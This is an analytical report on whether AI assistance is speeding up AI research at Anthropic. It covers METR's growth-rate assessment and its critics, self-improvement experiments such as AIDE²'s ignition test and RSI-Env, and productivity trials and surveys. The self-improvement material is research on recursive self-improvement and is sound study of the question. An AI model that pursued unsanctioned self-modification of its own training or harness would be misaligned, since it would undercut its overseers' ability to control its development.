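METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and headcount, and Anthropic's measurements of how efficient its training had become. They also saw staff surveys, counts of merged code and spending on AI agents over time, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic declined some requests for information it considered too sensitive, and Brinsa notes that METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

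METR's main benchmark result is that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgement, which draws on non-public evidence, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the real figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though some disagreed.

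This assessment includes unreleased models, which is its main advantage over anything outsiders could do. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access. That date is also closer than a public release date to when a model could start helping with research.

According to thezvi, the scores of the newer internal models rule out the possibility that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. He says someone looking only at public models could argue that it was.

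They don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the data well. This version is plausible because Mythos Preview can't have helped to build itself, so if Anthropic's use of the model sped up research, the effect should appear in its successors.

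The internal models also add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, have the same dates as public models, and their scores differ from those of the public models by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. dprkay infers that each internal model and its public counterpart come from the same pretrained model.

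METR's confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It omits error from the choice of models, the choice of date, and the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which determines how many AECI points an improvement is worth.

Brinsa reports that changing this assumption gives ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

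| Estimate for Anthropic | Growth-rate ratio |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same with other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| dprkay's version with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
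| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The baseline is another weak point. A ratio of 1.9 and a recent pace of 29 points a year imply an earlier pace of about 15. If Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025 and its normal pace was closer to 20, the ratio of recent to normal pace would be about 1.45. METR names a slow baseline as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration.

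METR says its estimate may also be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers and because causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR allowed for. By contrast, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, lists signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. It also says that AECI growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

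### How METR arrived at 80%

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, largely by ruling out alternatives and checking whether the remaining explanation was large enough. In the German translation, METR started from the view that any large acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising. New ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute, so doubling the pace would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, and also had headcount data and records of which staff had contributed to which improvements.

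AI assistance was the input that had clearly grown very fast. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now they try far more ideas. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In informal Slack polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

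METR therefore judged the figure to be 80% by weighing these pieces of evidence. If the pace exactly doubled, for example, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Other changes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2 times the old one, and AI would have multiplied that by a further 1.67.

Under Greenblatt's formula, for software progress to become 1.67 times as fast with unchanged compute, research labour must become about 2.5 times as productive. That is believable for a company whose staff report a twelvefold gain. A real twelvefold gain would, by the same formula, make progress almost four times as fast, which nobody has observed.

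The timing complicates this attribution. METR thinks that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now, but that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The acceleration dates from October 2025, so if the pace has been steady since then, the other causes must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew.

Alternatively, the pace may have kept rising since October 2025, with AI adding to the earlier causes. The ratio of 1.9 would then be an average of a smaller acceleration at first and a larger one now. This would look more like compounding and would fit the signs of recent faster growth that METR mentions, but we can't tell from the published ratio which account is right.

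Outsiders can't resolve this from the public version of METR's report. The full report that METR gave Anthropic is about 100 pages long, and thezvi notes that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and did so. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them. METR says the public must therefore rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

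### Acceleration or a late arrival?

Anthropic largely accepted the findings. McCandlish wrote in his statement in ETV Bharat that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He also promised that Anthropic would release a report within weeks, with its own analysis of the pace and of where it stands under its safety policy.

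thezvi found the result unsurprising and made only a minor update to his views. He was more surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He added that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, while allowing that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation needs the pace to keep rising, and a ratio of 1.9 would be just as consistent with a pace that rose once and then stayed level.

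In a November 2026 post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, at different times. The ECI record began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but this reflected a speed-up at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the record. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled, a change visible even in Epoch's public scores. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company has only doubled its pace. On this account, Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

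This explanation predicts the modest change in Epoch's overall record in 2026. It would also explain why METR's ratio falls when other companies' models are included, if those companies' earlier speed-up raises the baseline. It is compatible with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025.

If reinforcement learning explains the late change, the reason would have to be the scale at which Anthropic used it and not its first use, because Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Much of that evidence is not public, so readers have to decide how much weight to give METR's judgement against a simpler account of the public scores.

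The next few models should help decide between the two explanations. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should stay near 29 AECI points a year until the benefits of reinforcement learning run out, and then slow down. It would be evidence for METR's explanation if the pace kept rising without faster growth in compute or staff, or if OpenAI, which has already had its gains from the move to reasoning models, sped up a second time.

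Another objection is that faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over to real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* relies mostly on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic hasn't released comparable details of its models' performance on real internal tasks. His comparison is a good reason for caution about what the AECI measures, but it can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic, because Anthropic's researchers may have gained more or less from AI than researchers elsewhere.

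Davidson separates two conclusions that people have drawn from METR's findings. He now thinks it much more likely that AI research will soon be fully automated, because models are already better at research than he had realized and are improving faster. He thinks it only moderately more likely that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which progress would keep accelerating after full automation even with fixed compute.

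He also thinks there is evidence for a stronger feedback loop whether or not AI supplied most of the extra research effort. If it did, better models help research more than he had thought. If it didn't, progress doubled without a large increase in effort, so each unit of effort must have produced more progress than expected, which also strengthens the loop. This second inference is weaker if the extra progress came from a one-time opportunity such as reinforcement learning, because returns would fall once the easy gains ran out and couldn't sustain an acceleration.

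## Experiments that compare model generations as researchers

Better models arrived at Anthropic together with more staff, more computing power and new training methods, so it is hard to tell which of these sped up its research. An experiment can separate the causes by giving two groups the same research problem, computing power and time, but different AI models. If the group with the better model makes a larger improvement, and the difference is too large to be chance, the model caused the difference.

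Such an experiment measures something narrower than the regression slope. In the growth model, help from AI multiplies research effort by e^(θC), while rising difficulty depends on how good the algorithms already are. Two groups that start from the same algorithms face the same difficulty, so it cancels out:

λθ = ln(improvement with the better model / improvement with the weaker model) / difference in capability

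If a model that scores 6 ECI points higher produces 1.5 times the improvement, λθ is about 0.07 per point. That is the feedback on its own. To find out whether gains compound, the experimenters would also have to vary the starting point, as in these invented results:

| | Starting from last year's system | Starting from this year's system |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 4 points | 2.5 points |
| Better model | 6 points | 3.75 points |

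The better model produces 1.5 times as much improvement as the weaker one in both columns, so the feedback is strong. But the historical record would contain only the 4 points that the weaker model added last year and the 3.75 that the better model added this year. Gains would seem to shrink slightly as models improve, and nobody could tell from those two numbers that the models had helped. No published study seems to have measured all four cells.

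### The ignition test

The most direct attempt is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI. It describes AIDE², a system in which one AI agent rewrites another agent's *harness*, the code around a model that controls what it tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its results. The language models stay the same throughout.

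The agent being improved spends a fixed budget on a set of AI research tasks, such as training a small model to reach a target score. Its grade is its average result on data it never sees. A second agent reads the grades of all earlier versions and proposes a rewrite of the best one, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the grade rises. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749.

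In that run, the staff-built agent proposed all the rewrites. For progress to speed up, the improved agent would have to be better at proposing rewrites than the agent that produced it. Srikanth and colleagues checked this with what they call the *ignition test*. They had the version from step 47 propose rewrites in three new runs of 50 steps, and had the staff-built agent do the same in three others. All six runs started from the same agent.

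| Agent proposing the rewrites | Average final grade | Steps to reach its final level |
|---|---|---|
| Improved by AIDE² | 0.780 | About 20 |
| Built by Weco's staff | 0.782 | About 40 |

The difference of 0.002 in the final grades is too small to be meaningful, since Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as noise elsewhere in the paper. They call the test inconclusive because final grades varied a lot between runs and they had only three runs per agent. Results vary by chance because the search takes a different path each time and the grading is noisy. If the system accepts a bad rewrite because of a lucky grade, every later step builds on it. Three complete runs of the original process accepted seven, four and two rewrites.

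The improved agent's faster start is more interesting, but it comes from the same few runs, and nobody could have known the "final level" in advance. Both agents may also have reached the limit of what a better harness can do on these tasks. In that case, their final grades would match even if one agent were much better at the job, and speed would be the better outcome to measure.

Srikanth and colleagues don't say how many runs a reliable comparison would need, but a standard calculation gives an estimate. If the final grades of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, a test with three runs per agent has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03, which is two fifths of the original eight-day run's total gain. Detecting a difference of 0.01 with the same probability would take 17 runs per agent, and 0.005 would take 64. If the standard deviation is 0.02, a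 difference of 0.01 would also take 64.

A reasonable total is therefore 34 runs instead of six. Each would take about four days at the pace of the original run, and they could all run at once, so the obstacle is money. Srikanth and colleagues say further runs are prohibitively expensive, partly because they would also want to test every final agent on separate benchmarks.

The improved agent was already better at research on some of those benchmarks, scoring 1,713 against 1,511 on a set of programming contests and 0.730 against 0.708 on machine-learning competitions. If more runs confirmed that it was no better at improving agents, skill at research tasks would be a poor guide to the strength of the feedback.

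### Gains on the target, losses elsewhere

The ignition test kept the language model fixed, so it can't show what a new generation of models would add. Qu, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the model in *RSI-Env*. They started with Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small language model, in a simple harness, and gave one of three systems up to 30 hours to improve it by training the model or rewriting the harness. The three systems were the Qwen system itself, with each new version taking over from the last, and two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra.

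In four of the tasks, the improver had an open or broad goal and no benchmark scores to guide it. Qu and colleagues tested the result on science questions, competition mathematics, computer tasks and factual questions. The table gives the average change across those four tests in percentage points, calculated from Qu and colleagues' scores.

| Goal | Qwen system improving itself | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
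|---|---|---|---|
| Open | +0.8 | −6.4 | +2.2 |
| Reasoning | −0.9 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Computer tasks | +5.5 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Knowledge | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

In the knowledge row, the average score barely moved because large changes cancelled out. When the Qwen system tried to improve its own knowledge, its accuracy on factual questions rose from 82% to 88%, but its accuracy on science questions fell from 65% to 53% and its success on computer tasks fell from 12% to 6%. The run was a success if judged only by its target, so an experiment about general progress has to measure more than the skill the researchers were trying to improve.

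Qu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are not consistently better improvers. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol by an average of 2.6 points across the four goals, as we would expect if newer models help more. But more than half of that difference comes from seven mathematics problems in the open-goal run. With one run for each combination, the results can't support a conclusion either way.

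The improvers also worked for very different lengths of time. The Qwen system ran for 25 to 29 hours, Astra for 4 to 7 hours and Sol for little more than an hour. Stopping early is a weakness in a model that works alone, but a human researcher would have told Sol to continue.

In the knowledge run, the Qwen system first rewrote its harness and reached 85%. The rewritten system then produced 48 training examples, trained on them and reached 88%, so an improved system did improve itself again. However, nobody gave the original system the same second round, so we don't know whether the rewrite made the system better at improving itself.

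### From 3-fold to 52-fold on one task

Anthropic has the longest series of comparisons between models. With every release, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

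Because the task stays the same, this is good evidence that the models have become much better at this kind of work. The size of the speed-up is less informative because, as Anthropic warns, it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and isn't a real-world training speed-up. If training a flagship model became 52 times as efficient, the next model would score about 26 ECI points higher under the growth model's conversion, but the record rose by only about 16 points between March 2025 and March 2026.

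Models have much less room to improve code that experts have already optimized. In METR's test with the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 found only a further 1.5% improvement. The code that trains flagship models is probably more like the speedrun code than the code in Anthropic's test.

Some speed-ups also disappear outside the test. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, then put those programs into real training runs. With the best agent from AIDE², the program crashed in training or lost more than half of its measured speed-up in 32% of cases, compared with 39% for the staff-built agent.

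Anthropic's task also leaves out the choice of what to work on. To test that skill, the company collected 129 moments at which its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked different models to propose one instead. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, judged the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the models beat it only about 20% of the time. Models are improving at research judgement too, but the gain on this measure is much smaller than the jump from 3 to 52.

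A longer project had a similar limit. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which it would need to do to help build the next flagship.

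### Developers with and without AI

At AI companies, models still contribute to research mostly through the people who use them. The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic and mainly use the models as assistants. Experiments on agents working alone therefore miss much of the effect that earlier models have on building later ones.

The best-known trial with people is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers for 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

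The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But their beliefs about the effect on their speed were off by nearly 40 percentage points, which is still relevant because much of the later evidence consists of what people believe.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part before, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. METR considers both estimates of the time saved unreliable and probably too low.

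The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 25%. But if developers held back half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving would be only 17%.

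Other problems appeared after the random draw. Developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the data still suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, but the method no longer works.

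Both trials compared AI with no AI, so neither directly compared one generation of models with the next. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster combines the effects of better models, more practice, lower pay and a smaller group of developers.

### What people report about themselves

Surveys give much larger figures than the trials:

| Respondents | Date | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 349 technical workers, surveyed by METR | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times the value, 3 times the speed |
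| 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | 4 times the output |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | October 2026 | About 12 times as productive |

The early trial can't refute these answers, because the models have changed so much since then. It does give a reason to discount them.

METR (2026) asked about value and speed separately because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, which is much faster but may add little to the project. Anthropic reduced this problem in its March survey by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway.

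The METR survey contains other signs of exaggeration. METR's staff, who know about the early trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the published work of two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

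Records of finished work avoid some of these problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code per person. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps only with coding, a common economic formula gives a total output of 8^0.5 times the old level, or about 2.8 times.

The result hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and it stays within 3% of 2.8 over a wide range of assumptions. If extra code can't make up for the shortage, people must have moved time out of coding and still produced eight times as much code, so AI must have made them extremely fast at coding and freed many hours for other tasks. If it can, they must have moved time into coding, and a smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code.

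The estimate depends much more on what the code is worth. In METR's early trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines of code for the same kind of task when they had AI. After correcting for this and allowing for AI to help less with important code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1. His best guess is about 2.5, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. By Greenblatt's formula, even the full 2.8 would speed up research as a whole by a factor of only about 1.8 if compute stayed the same.

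### A trial that could settle the question

A company could measure the feedback directly by randomly assigning its current model to some research teams and an older model to others. Every team would start from the same code and have the same compute and three months to improve a small model. The company would then train one model with each team's methods, and outside evaluators would test these models on a broad set of benchmarks that the teams had never seen. The outcome would be how many points each team's methods added to the benchmark score.

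Comparing a new model with an older one avoids much of the trouble in METR's follow-up. People who refuse to work without AI may agree to use an older model. The company would also assign the projects, so participants couldn't hold back the ones where AI helps most.

The number of teams needed depends on how much they differ. The calculations below assume that a typical team does about 1.65 times better or worse than average, that the current model is 6 ECI points ahead of the older one, and that twice the research effort brings twice the improvement.

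| Help per ECI point | Improvement compared with the older model | Teams per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.2 times | About 125 |
| 9% | 1.7 times | 16 |
| 15% | 2.5 times | 6 |

The trial would need about 26 teams per group, or 13 years of team time in total, to distinguish the 9% implied by engineers' reports from the calibration's 15% threshold. The models also need to be several points apart. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 differ by one point, and at 9% per point the trial would need more than 500 teams per group to detect the difference.

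The experiment would need far fewer teams if each team completed two projects, one with each model, in random order. If three quarters of the variance between results comes from lasting differences between teams, nine teams could provide as much evidence as 52 teams that each use only one model. But a team that used the newer model first might apply what it learned to its second project, which would make the older model look too good.

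Even so, the company would be slowing down some of its own research. If the 9% figure is right, teams with the older model would work at about 60% of the normal pace. In the trial with 52 teams, the company would lose the equivalent of 2.7 years of one team's work, in addition to the compute. A company that is racing its competitors has little reason to accept this, and it may not want to publish the result. It could publish only the ratio between the groups and its confidence interval, which would reveal far less than the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

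It would also be hard to isolate the trial's older-model teams from the effects of newer models. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's recent code, so these teams would still be using tools that newer models had built, and they could pick up ideas from colleagues who had the newer model. Both effects would make the feedback look smaller than it is.

The harness also affects the results. In Srikanth and colleagues' tests on programming contests, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash with the best AIDE² harness outscored Claude Fable 5 with the original harness on the same budget. If the company had tuned its tools for the current model, the trial would partly measure the tools. The budget should include the cost of running the AI, because otherwise a team using a model that costs five times as much would get extra compute.

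A three-month trial with small models would also miss effects that appear only in a whole company, such as delays from waiting for reviewers or shared chips. But the company could repeat the trial with each major release to see whether the help per point is rising, as Cunningham and colleagues believe.

A version without people would run the ignition test with two generations of models in the same harness. Adding a second starting point, one generation later, would fill all four cells of the table. At 17 runs per cell, the experiment would take 68 runs, none of which would take a researcher off other work. This version would measure only what models achieve on their own, which is still the smaller part of their contribution.
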